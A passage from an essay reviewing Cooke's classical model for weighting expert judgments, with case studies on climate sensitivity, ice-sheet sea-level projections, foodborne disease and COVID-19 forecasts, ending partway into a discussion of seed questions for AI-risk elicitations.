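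Cooke designed the scores this way so that nobody could make up for poor accuracy by sounding certain. For example, in a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions on topics such as fish catches and spending on sport fishing. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, while their information scores on the targets varied less than sixfold. The expert with the worst accuracy also had the highest information score. Two of the experts received all the weight, split 65% to 35%.

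Low scores are common. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that about 27% of 322 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Most members of a typical panel therefore start with almost no weight, and optimising the cut-off often removes some of the others. One expert received all the weight in 13 of the 33 studies when item weights were optimised, and in 15 when global weights were. Cooke and Goossens report the same outcome in 15 of 45 earlier studies.

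Sometimes one expert receives all the weight because only that expert did well. More often, according to Colson and Cooke, adding a second expert's answers would have diluted the best expert's without improving the score. A client who thinks she has the combined view of ten specialists may therefore have the view of one, so a report should always state how many experts received weight.

### P-values as scores

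Statisticians normally use a p-value to decide whether to reject a hypothesis. They don't treat a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.8 as twice as good as one with 0.4, but the classical model gives an expert with a p-value of 0.8 twice the weight of an expert with 0.4 if their information scores are equal.

Hanea and Nane show that such a gap can mean little. They imagine two experts who give identical ranges on ten questions and differ only in four medians. One expert's four medians are exactly right, but the formula counts an answer equal to the median as falling below it. That puts too many answers in the expert's second interval and gives an accuracy score of 0.39. The other expert scores 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between experts who both score above 0.05.

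Cooke replies that he uses the p-value as a familiar measure of how well the data support an expert's probabilities, not to reject anyone. In *Building on Foundations*, he answers critics of his mixture of classical tests and subjective probability by saying that a bicycle obeys Newton's laws but nobody can derive its design from them. He thinks combining experts is likewise an engineering problem, and that analysts should judge a design by how well it works.

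This is a reasonable defence of mixing methods, but it doesn't justify giving one accurate expert twice the weight of another because of a difference in accuracy that may be due to luck. A simple alternative would be to treat all experts above an accuracy threshold as equally accurate and weight them by their information scores.

The chi-square curve fits poorly with only ten seed questions, which adds a smaller error. Counting every possible result for ten questions gives exact p-values of about 0.01 for A and 0.74 for B, instead of 0.014 and 0.55. B's weight would rise only from 95% to 97%, but the error could matter more when experts have similar scores. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduces another score that allows an exact test of accuracy.

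The test also assumes that the questions are independent. An expert who is too optimistic about the economy may miss on every question about rents for the same reason, but the formula counts each miss as separate evidence against her. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing varied seed questions.

### Gaming the scores

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest about each question. Cooke's proof covers only average probabilities over many questions, so experts could still gain by answering individual questions dishonestly.

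An expert who knows nothing about the subject could get more weight than B. If there are ten seeds about percentages, all with true answers between 2 and 98, she could give quantiles of 1, 2 and 99 on five of them and 1, 98 and 99 on the other five. All ten true answers would fall within her ranges, five above her medians and five below, so her accuracy would be 0.55, the same as B's. Her information score would be 1.5, higher than B's, because each answer puts 45% of the probability into a single percentage point.

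Cooke accepts that gaming is possible in theory but says it would be easy to spot. In all his applications, he suspected only one expert of letting business interests affect the answers. An analyst would certainly notice the answers above but might miss a milder version. Requiring experts to explain their answer to every seed question would make gaming harder.

Cooke also argues, in *Response to discussants* (2008), that scoring each question separately would be worse. He imagines two forecasters who each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of the days given 15%, and so on. The second is badly calibrated, because it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The quadratic score, a standard score for single forecasts in which higher is better,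 gives the first forecaster 0.665 and the second 0.835.

Cooke takes this as proof that such scores rank the wrong forecaster higher. But the second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, and a client who noticed the pattern would know to carry an umbrella only on wet days. The example shows that a poorly calibrated forecaster can still be useful, which is also a problem for a model that puts calibration first.

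### Giving experts no weight

Experts spend days on an elicitation, and many then learn that their answers received no weight. Clients sometimes find this unfair or worry that the panel will object, but Cooke and Goossens say that experts have overwhelmingly supported being scored. Cooke considers a method fair if it treats all experts as equal at the start and separates them only by their answers to the seed questions. By that standard, weighting them by reputation would be less fair.

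He also says that experts with zero weight are still useful. Their rationales stay in the record, their answers help set the background range, and they show whether the result would hold if a weighted expert were removed. In a study of ice sheets, removing one expert with zero weight lowered the combination's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

Cooke also claims, less convincingly, that other experts have already contributed what those given no weight know. The scores measure how well people state their uncertainty, so they can't show whether someone with narrow ranges and many misses knew an important fact that nobody else did. A discussion before the final answers would give the others a chance to hear it. If a client still prefers equal weights, Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection as long as the equally weighted combination is acceptably accurate.

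### Relying on a few seeds

With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect an average of 0.5 true answers below her 5% quantile and 0.5 above her 95% quantile. Statisticians often want at least five expected observations in each category, which would take 100 seed questions. Cooke agrees that ten can reveal only large differences between experts, but he considers ten an acceptable compromise because the differences are usually large and more questions would tire the panel.

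Dropping one question can change the scores a lot. Suppose the analyst removes a seed question whose true answer fell below A's 5% quantile but between B's 5% and 50% quantiles. A's accuracy rises from 0.014 to 0.063, while B's barely changes, from 0.55 to 0.57. If their information scores stay the same, A's weight rises from 5% to 18%, or from zero to 18% with an accuracy cut-off of 0.05.

Analysts using the classical model routinely repeat the calculation, leaving out one seed question or one expert at a time. Cooke says that removing one of ten seed questions often changes accuracy scores by a factor of two or three. A change of that size matters little when one expert's score is a thousand times the next expert's, but it can change the result when the scores are closer.

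In a study of Dutch office rents, five experts answered 16 seed questions, and one of them, a portfolio manager, received all the optimised weight. Removing any one of eight of the seeds changed the final distributions about as much as the experts differed from each other. Cooke and Goossens traced this to how the experts ranked below first place. Combining the best expert with the third would have scored higher than using the best alone, but the cut-off rule doesn't allow an analyst to skip the second expert, who was more accurate than the third. Dropping certain seeds moved the third expert into second place and so allowed that combination.

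In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Cooke's Classical Model*, De Nooy (2025) repeated the exercise on 49 studies. Accuracy scores for combinations with item weights became more stable once a study had 17 or more seeds, but few studies had that many. Global weights showed no clear trend. Larger panels were less sensitive to the loss of one expert. Organisers who can't find more seeds can at least publish the target distributions that result from leaving out each seed in turn. If these distributions lead to different decisions, the client shouldn't rely on the weights.

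## Whether weighting experts by performance improves the result

Even stable weights may not improve the answers to the target questions. The true answers to those questions rarely become known, so researchers test the weights on seed questions instead.

The easiest test uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result. Cooke and Goossens ran this test on the Delft database, which covers 45 studies and 521 experts in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and banking. Colson and Cooke (2017) repeated it on 33 later studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of the 78 studies. In the later group, the combined score (accuracy multiplied by information) was typically 3.4 times as high for performance weights as for equal weights. This is weak evidence because the analyst chooses the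 cut-off that scores best on the same questions.

Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst uses some of the seed questions, called the training set, to weight the experts, then scores the weighted combination on the rest. With ten seeds, the analyst might use eight to set the weights and two for scoring. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ways to choose those two, so the analyst repeats the calculation for each and averages the scores.

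Colson and Cooke chose to train the weights on 80% of the seed questions as a compromise, because weights based on only a few questions vary widely and a large training set leaves few questions to test them on. Even at 80%, the weights can change greatly from one split to another. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one split, and seven of those eight received no weight in some splits and all of it in others. Cross-validation can therefore support the weighting method without showing that the weights in a particular study are right.

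### The early disputes

Clemen was the first to ask how the classical model performs on questions that didn't help set the weights. He took 14 studies from the Delft database and removed one seed question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies. When they expanded the analysis to 40 studies in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), they found no significant difference.

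Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have performed equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast on the tail that was removed. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

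The example depends on an exact tie, so it is less damaging than it looks. On average across all possible results of ten tosses, leaving one out fairly tests how well weights based on the other nine predict it.

Coding errors also made the early results hard to trust. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) lists discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's scores and the published ones, and reports that Flandoli and colleagues had optimised the weights incorrectly. The corrections didn't always favour Cooke's model. In a study of the volcano Vesuvius, performance weights were narrowly ahead in Flandoli and colleagues' figures, with a combined score of 0.377 against 0.365, but well behind after the code was corrected, at 0.231 against 0.380.

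Justin Eggstaff and colleagues wrote the code behind those corrected figures. In 2014 they published results for every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Some of their splits set the weights using a single question, which gives almost no information about an expert.

### The larger tests

Colson and Cooke applied this code to their 33 studies, using the 80% splits. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least that many wins would be about 1 in 1,000. But on new questions, the score for performance weights was typically 1.4 times that for equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. Across individual studies, this ratio ranged from 7.5, for errors by flight crews, to less than 0.5, for the effectiveness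 of surgery.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the analysis to 49 studies and 516 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies, and the geometric mean of the ratio between their combined scores was 1.63. Unless some of the earlier results changed in recalculation, performance weights must have beaten equal weights in all 16 added studies. The chance of 42 or more wins by luck alone would be about 1 in 5 million, but this somewhat overstates the evidence because several studies came from the same projects and so weren't fully independent.

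Only 133 of the 516 experts (26%) passed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, although most panels had one or two who did. Performance weighting seems to work by identifying those people. Performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights in panels where the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high where it was lower.

### Why the choice of score decides the verdict

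Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights because they produced narrower distributions, even though they were less accurate. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, equal weights had an average information score of about 0.5, and performance weights had about twice that. Multiplying these by the accuracy scores, as Cooke does, gives roughly 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27 for equal weights and 0.43 × 1.0 = 0.43 for performance weights, which is 1.6 times as high. Performance weights are therefore better by Cooke's product, although equal weights score higher on accuracy alone.

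Multiplying the accuracy and information scores treats a doubling of information as worth as much as a doubling of accuracy, and nothing in the data shows that this is the right trade-off. But reversing the result would take a large change, since the analyst would have to cube the accuracy scores just to make the two methods perform about the same.

The accuracy gap is also hard to interpret because a test on two questions is very crude. The table shows every score a combination can get under the model's standard formula.

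| Where the two true answers fall | Accuracy score | How often this happens if the combination is perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the 90% ranges, one above its median and one below | 0.94 | 40.5% |
| Inside the 90% ranges, both on the same side of the median | 0.36 | 40.5% |
| One inside and one outside | 0.19 | 18% |
| Both outside | 0.03 or less | 1% |

A perfectly calibrated combination would average 0.56 on this test, but one with ranges so wide that they always contained the truth would average 0.65, provided its medians were too high as often as too low. So the test can reward ranges that are too wide. Equal weights may have scored higher because they were better calibrated or because their ranges were too wide, and we can't tell which from the averages. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*,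 consider the loss of accuracy modest, and note that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% range.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A regulator sizing a flood barrier needs to know how severe a flood could be, so a range that is too narrow could be disastrous. A health agency deciding which of two programmes to fund may get no help from ranges so wide they overlap almost completely.

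A client who only wants a best estimate cares about how close it is to the truth, which neither of Cooke's scores measures. Performance weights do fairly well by this standard too. In 74% of the held-out predictions that Eggstaff and colleagues generated, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one.

However, equal weights can achieve most of the improvement in accuracy if the analyst combines the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. Cooke and colleagues compared these methods on 570 seed questions. The average of the medians typically had an error 65% larger than the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 46% larger than the median of the equally weighted distribution. These figures imply that equal weights produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did. Even that probably overstates the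 advantage of performance weights, because the comparison tested them on the same seed questions used to set them.

In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their medians was 533 and the true number was 200. The medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

### Scrambling the panels

Performance weights can help only if some experts are reliably better than others. An expert might have scored badly because of an off day or unlucky questions. Cooke and colleagues call this explanation the random expert hypothesis and test it by shuffling each panel's answers.

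Suppose 15 experts have each answered ten seed questions. For each question, a computer randomly assigns the 15 answers to 15 imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert has a mixture of real people's answers. The computer then scores the imaginary panel and repeats this 1,000 times. If luck explains the differences between the real experts, the real panel's scores should look like those of a typical imaginary panel.

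The average accuracy of the real experts was above the scrambled median in 42 of the 49 studies. In 20 studies, it was higher than in 95% of the scrambled panels, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies. The best scores and the spread of scores also tended to be higher in the real panels. The differences were clearer in studies with more seed questions, which is a good reason to write more of them.

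This is strong evidence that experts' skill at stating uncertainty is consistent across questions within a study. It doesn't show that the skill carries over to the target questions, which may be harder or require different knowledge. Some of the consistency may also come from habit, since a person who gives narrow ranges on one question probably gives them on the next.

Equal weights can make sense even when some experts are better than others, contrary to Cooke and colleagues' argument that anyone who weights experts equally is assuming they don't really differ. Suppose expert A is typically off by 10 points and expert B by 12, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The plain average of the two is typically off by only 8.5 points, because some of their errors cancel, so an analyst who correctly identified A as the better expert and gave A all the weight would do worse on average.

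### The case for equal weights

Performance weights must also be estimated, usually from about ten questions, and errors in those estimates can harm the result more than the weighting improves it. This is a good reason for caution even after the random-expert test. Cooke and colleagues cite Winkler and colleagues (2018) as sceptics of the superiority of performance weights, and complain that such critics need only raise doubts.

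Colson and Cooke cite IARPA's forecasting tournament as support for performance weighting. The winning team chose its superforecasters by their record, which in effect gave no weight to 98% of its participants. This shows that selecting people by performance can work, but the team had more than 3,000 people to choose from. An analyst with eight specialists and ten seed questions has far less data.

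Hemming and colleagues tried the classical model on the final answers from the Great Barrier Reef study. Across the groups, performance weights and equal weights had about the same median accuracy score, 0.36 in most versions. The optimised performance weights had median information scores of about 1.6, compared with 1.14 for equal weights. But in some groups, the best estimates from optimised weighting were further from the truth than those of the median participant. The comparison used the same questions to set and test the weights, which should have favoured performance weights. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to.

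More recent work has looked mainly at how to score experts (Nane and Cooke, 2024) and at how stable the results are. In her 2025 thesis, de Nooy found that item weights and optimised global weights were generally more robust than equal weights when she removed an expert or a seed. A robust combination can still be consistently wrong, so this doesn't settle whether the weights improve predictions.

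Performance weights probably give somewhat more useful distributions when a panel has good seed questions and at least one well-calibrated expert. Organisers can calculate both the performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations from the same answers, so they should publish both, along with their study's cross-validation results. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be the better choice if performance weights do better on the full set of seed questions but worse on held-out ones. If an organiser can't find suitable seed questions, an equally weighted average of full distributions is a reasonable alternative.

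### Structured against unstructured judgment

The benefit of consulting several experts and averaging their distributions looks much clearer than the benefit of weighting them by performance. This matters to the many clients whose alternative to an elicitation is asking one trusted adviser. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the equally weighted combination passed the 5% test of accuracy in 32, while only about a quarter of the individual experts did. Equal weights don't depend on the seeds, so this result avoids the circularity that affects performance weights.

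A client could do better still by asking only the best expert, but credentials and reputation are poor guides to who that is.

The result also depends on how the analyst averages the experts' answers. When Hemming and colleagues averaged the ends of people's 90% ranges, the combined ranges contained the true value 77% of the time in the median group. Averaging the full distributions raised this to 85%. Colson and Cooke report a similar problem with averaging quantiles, which produced combinations that failed the 5% test in 18 of their 33 studies.

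These comparisons test only parts of a structured procedure. The individual experts also answered carefully written questions and had to state their uncertainty, while an adviser on the phone may never state theirs. Experiments comparing Delphi with ordinary discussion groups come closer to a direct comparison. Delphi usually does better, but many of the experiments used students. A better test would randomly assign specialists to give informal advice or take part in a full elicitation.

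## Reading a finished elicitation: climate, ice sheets and disease

Nobody has run that experiment, so a reader usually has to judge a finished elicitation from the evidence it provides. Some of the best examples to learn from are in climate science and public health, because other researchers have compared the results with later assessments, rival analyses of the same answers or actual events.

### Climate sensitivity

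Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Nobody can measure it directly, and climate models give different values, largely because they simulate clouds differently.

Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists individually and published each distribution separately. Fifteen gave central estimates between about 2 and 4 °C, with ranges of very different widths. The sixteenth gave a value well below 1 °C and a very narrow range. Averaging all 16 would have lowered the central estimate slightly and hidden that one scientist completely rejected the others' view.

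The US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP, 2008) saw an advantage in interviews like these because social pressure in a group can keep people from discussing extreme views. But the scientists don't hear each other's arguments, so some of the spread in their answers may come from evidence that only a few of them had read.

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 climate scientists for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories of radiative forcing*. The scientists estimated how much hotter 2050 would be than 2000 under a moderate rise in greenhouse warming. Their median estimates ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and some experts' middle 50% ranges didn't overlap. Ten of the 14 also put the chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5 °C at more than 17%.

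The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, put the likely range at 2 to 4.5 °C in 2007. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C and gave a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C. If the probability outside each 2021 range is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of more than 4.5 °C is between 5% and 17%. Most of the experts interviewed for the 2010 study had therefore put more weight on high values than the IPCC later did. The IPCC's range is also a judgment by experts, though one based on more evidence, so the difference doesn't prove the interviewed experts wrong.

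Most of the 14 experts also expected research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly over the next 20 years. The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity narrowed faster than that. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* attributes this to an unprecedented combination of different kinds of evidence, and notes that the latest models disagree more than the previous generation did.

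Millner and colleagues (2013) point out in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* that standard methods assume a single probability distribution can express what an expert knows, which some decision theorists dispute. A scientist who distrusts every available model may still draw a curve because the interviewer asks for one. The scientist's written reasons are then the best guide to how seriously to take the curve.

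### The first ice-sheet study and its critics

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest source of uncertainty about future sea level. Satellites have observed them for only a few decades, and models crudely represent or omit some of the ways they might collapse.

Bamber and Aspinall (2013) approached 26 specialists for *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, and 13 responded. The experts estimated how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100, and the classical model weighted their answers. With about 3.5 °C of warming, the combined estimate of sea level rise from 2010 to 2100 had a median of 29 cm and a 95% quantile of 84 cm.

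Critics pointed out that the experts hadn't estimated that total. The analysts had to calculate it by fitting curves to each ice sheet's quantiles and assuming how the ice sheets were correlated and that the rate of sea-level rise would increase linearly. Changing only the lowest value the curves allowed moved the 95% quantile to 117 cm or 70 cm. The critics also tried a method that gave all the experts equal weight, which lowered it to 53 cm.

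In *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that the critics' method amounted to averaging the experts' quantiles, which performs badly on seed questions. They also corrected the critics' claim that the weights depended on the experts' self-ratings. Their reply defended the weights well but the tail less well. They accepted that other curves were possible, and a planner who read only "84 cm" wouldn't have known how much that figure depended on the curve.

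### The 2019 study

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, removed some of these assumptions. They asked experts how much each ice sheet would have added to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, so nobody had to convert a rate into a total. They also asked them how the processes depended on each other.

Twenty-two experts attended two-day workshops, 13 in Washington and nine near London. They considered two scenarios, with warming levelling off in 2100 at 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Specifying the temperature instead of emissions kept the dispute about climate sensitivity out of their answers. The experts discussed what the questions meant, then privately answered them along with 16 seed questions. Few changed their answers after seeing provisional results on the second day.

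The organisers set the cut-off for statistical accuracy at 0.01 so that both workshops would be represented, and eight experts passed it. The optimised cut-off would have kept only two. Bamber and colleagues then added projections for other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming seawater.

| Rise by 2100 | Median | 17% to 83% quantiles | 5% to 95% quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
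| Ice sheets, 2 °C path | 26 cm | 12 to 53 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| Ice sheets, 5 °C path | 51 cm | 22 to 112 cm | 7 to 178 cm |
| All causes, 2 °C path | 69 cm | 49 to 98 cm | 36 to 126 cm |
| All causes, 5 °C path | 111 cm | 79 to 174 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

The IPCC's 2013 assessment gave the ice sheets a median of 19 cm and a likely range of 6 to 35 cm under its highest emissions scenario. Bamber and colleagues got an upper limit of 94 cm after adjusting their results to match that scenario's temperature, nearly three times the IPCC's 35 cm. Much of the difference probably comes from kinds of rapid collapse that the experts took seriously and the earlier models mostly left out.

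### What drives the ice-sheet numbers

The experts' answers about dependence had a large effect on the extremes. The organisers asked each expert, for example, how likely Greenland's meltwater runoff was to exceed the expert's 95% quantile for it if the flow of ice into the sea exceeded the expert's 95% quantile for that flow. The answer would be 5% if the two were independent, but some experts gave much higher figures. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reanalysed the answers for the 5 °C path. The chance that the ice sheets add more than 2 m to sea level by 2100 rose from 1% assuming independence to 4.8% with the experts' dependence, although the average rise stayed at about 59 cm.

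A sceptical reader might suspect that performance weights produced the high estimates. The supplement by Bamber and colleagues suggests the opposite. For the 5 °C path in 2100, before the organisers added about 8 cm for the existing trend, the average contribution was:

- 86 cm with equal weights for all 20 experts whose answers the organisers used
- 63 cm with equal weights for the eight who passed the cut-off
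- 59 cm with performance weights for those eight

Excluding 12 experts therefore lowered the average by about a quarter, while the exact weights of the other eight hardly mattered.

Those eight still disagreed widely. Kurowicka and colleagues report that one expert's 95% quantile was just under 1 m and another's was 2.1 m. The two experts with the most weight, who together held 58% of it, gave averages of 79 cm and 43 cm.

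The supplement also describes a mistake in the wording. The organisers had asked about "discharge", the ice that flows off the land into the sea. Some of that ice rests on ground below sea level and already displaces water, so losing it raises the sea by less than its full volume. The organisers noticed the ambiguity only during the second workshop. Four of the 22 experts had counted all the ice. One of the four had a lot of weight, and the organisers used an ice-sheet model to correct that person's answers for Antarctica. They also dropped two experts who had misread other definitions. These were specialists who had two days of discussion and were using well-established physical terms, so similar misunderstandings are likely in studies of newer subjects. If a study reports none, its organisers may not have checked for them.

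### How well the ice-sheet results hold up

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but one partial test is to compare the two workshops, which were a small replication. When each group's weights were optimised separately, the American median for the 5 °C path was 48 cm and the 95% quantile was 157 cm, compared with 42 cm and 198 cm for the Europeans. These results are fairly close, although only two Europeans passed the 0.01 cut-off and both groups had read the same research.

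*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* combined expert assessments of Antarctica with a model and with evidence about past ice. The three were consistent, but in one version, adding the observations changed the 90% range for 2100 only from 14–55 cm to 15–55 cm, so the data did little to distinguish between high and low forecasts. The results also depended considerably on how the analysts filled in the distributions between and beyond the experts' quantiles.

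The experts' uncertainty had grown since the first study. Bamber and colleagues attribute this to a better understanding of how complicated ice sheets are. That is plausible, but it also means the narrower ranges of 2013 were probably overconfident. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* is more doubtful about the whole approach. It argues that expert probabilities are valuable when organisers can find suitable experts and calibrate them against known data, but that this is difficult for events nobody has observed. One seed question in the 2013 study asked about the yearly gains and losses of Iceland's glaciers, and an expert could judge those well and still be wrong about the collapse of an Antarctic ice cliff.

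The results are useful even to a reader who distrusts the exact probabilities. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections of Future Sea Level Rise* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) identifies surface melting in Greenland as a dominant source of uncertainty for this century, so research funders can see where better measurements would help most. Other people can also use the published answers to try new methods. Lorenz and Fritz, for example, have rerun the elicitation with language models as the panel.

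The IPCC used the study cautiously in its sixth assessment. The sea-level chapter, *AR6 WGI Chapter 09*, bases its main ranges only on processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence, which gives a rise of 0.7 to 1.1 m by 2100 for 5 °C of warming. Substituting the experts' ice-sheet estimates gives 0.7 to 1.6 m, which the chapter treats as a low-confidence alternative. It also cites the experts' 95% quantile, about 2.3 m from all causes, in a "high-end storyline" for people planning cities and critical infrastructure, but says that nobody can yet robustly quantify the likelihood of such a rise.

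This seems a reasonable way to use an elicitation that goes well beyond the data. It gave planners a warning about what the models might be missing without presenting the experts' probabilities as established. But an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall still needs a probability, which the storyline doesn't supply.

### Foodborne disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a question that existing data came closer to answering. It wanted to know how much illness comes from food, but many germs that spread through food also spread through water, animals or contact with other people. If a region has 2 million *Salmonella* infections a year and half come from food, food causes 1 million of them. Surveillance can help estimate the total, but few countries can measure the share that comes from food.

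Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in WHO's *Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food to the Burden of Disease*, used the classical model to estimate the share due to food for 18 infectious diseases and for lead, in 14 regions. Interviewers asked 72 experts the seed questions by telephone, and the experts answered the target questions afterwards. The panels generally gave food a larger share for germs that live in animals, such as *Salmonella*, than for those that spread mainly between people, such as norovirus. WHO used the shares in its 2015 estimate that contaminated food caused 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths in 2010.

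In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) checked the experts' performance. There were 134 panels, one for each combination of hazard and region, with an average of 13 members, and each person sat on about 24 of them. Individual accuracy was generally lower than in other classical-model studies, which Aspinall and colleagues attribute to the study's constraints. Weighting the experts equally gave most panels acceptable accuracy but wide ranges, and weighting them by performance narrowed the ranges without losing that accuracy. Because the panels shared so many members, their results are much weaker evidence than 134 independent tests would be.

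### Forecasts during COVID-19

During the pandemic, researchers could check expert forecasts within months, which is rare. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict four outcomes by the end of the year, including the number of deaths in the United Kingdom. Everyone also gave ranges that they were 75% sure contained the true values. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), they report that 44% of the experts' ranges contained the true value, compared with 12% of the public's. The experts' median forecast was about 30,000 deaths, and the official count reached about 75,000.

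The experts did clearly better than the public but were still badly overconfident. All four questions concerned one pandemic, so anyone who failed to foresee the winter wave would probably get several of them wrong. The study was also a one-off survey, so it shows how experts perform without most of the structure of a formal elicitation.

McAndrew and Reich ran 13 surveys of infectious-disease modellers between February and May 2020, when few computer models were making public forecasts. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States* (2022), they found that an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions was more consistently accurate than any one expert's, although it was rarely the most accurate forecast on a given question.

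Once models were available, people did better than them on some forecasts and worse on others. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers and volunteers predicted cases better than the combined models did, with errors about 11% smaller two weeks ahead, but their errors for deaths were about 26% larger. A likely reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can calculate, while cases depend on how people and governments react.

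### Which conditions a new study meets

| Study | Evidence close to the target | Seed questions | When the answer becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | Past warming and well-understood physics, apart from clouds | None | Never directly, though later evidence narrows the range |
| Ice sheets, 2019 | A few decades of satellite data and partly agreed physics | 16 | From 2050 |
| Foodborne disease | Surveillance in some countries and well-understood biology | 10 to 15 | Only if countries measure the shares |
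| British COVID-19 survey | A few weeks of cases and deaths | None | After about eight months |

A food-safety expert's scores on seed questions about disease statistics are good evidence of how well she will estimate another disease statistic, but weaker evidence of how well she will estimate, for example, the chance that a pandemic will kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Organisers could write good seed questions about next year's outbreaks, but only a handful of past pandemics were that deadly, and past frequencies are little help in estimating the chance of one that starts in a laboratory.

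Agreed science also helps by limiting which answers are possible and letting outsiders find mistakes. In the ice-sheet study, the organisers could correct an expert's misreading of "discharge" because physics determines how much floating ice raises the sea. Nobody can make that kind of correction if experts disagree about the mechanism.

Individual answers are the easiest of these to provide, since the organisers already have them. Critics could test the 2013 ice-sheet result only because they had the experts' separate estimates. If a new study publishes only a combined distribution, readers can't tell whether its upper tail came from most of the panel, one heavily weighted expert or the analyst's choice of curve.

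## Finding questions that can test experts on AI

Organisers can test ice-sheet specialists with seed questions about glaciers that someone has measured. Nobody has measured an AI catastrophe, so seed questions for experts on that subject have to be about something else, and the organiser has to decide how loosely related they can be.

No published elicitation about AI risk appears to have used performance weights. SaferAI's cyber models in effect give every expert equal weight, and Saeri and colleagues selected people by experience. The nearest attempt is Zheng and Zhang's *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which weighted language models, rather than people, by their scores on seed questions before combining their answers to multiple-choice tests.

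Part of the reason is that experts are scarce, especially those who know both AI development and the area at risk, such as biology, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. The report adds that forecasting benchmarks haven't yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Hanea and Nane advise having a couple of specialists help write the seed questions, which makes the shortage worse because those specialists can't then join the panel.

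### How close a seed question can get

Organisers have used seed questions before when the targets were unprecedented. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* scored experts on past changes in food prices, then asked about prices after Britain left the European Union. In the Great Lakes study that Colson and Cooke describe, the seeds included fish catches in 2006, and the targets included what those catches would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species. In both studies, the targets involved new conditions but the same kind of quantity as the seeds.

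An elicitation about ransomware losses can meet that standard because insurers and police already count attacks and payments, but one about human extinction can't. The table shows how well six kinds of seed question suit a panel that is estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

| Seed question about | Closeness to the target | Time to an answer | Could an expert simply know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
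| Benchmark scores | Low, or moderate if the benchmark tests hacking or biology | Weeks to months | Yes, if she works for a developer and has seen unreleased models |
| Training compute and cost | Low | Months, or never if the developer keeps it secret | Yes, if she works for the developer |
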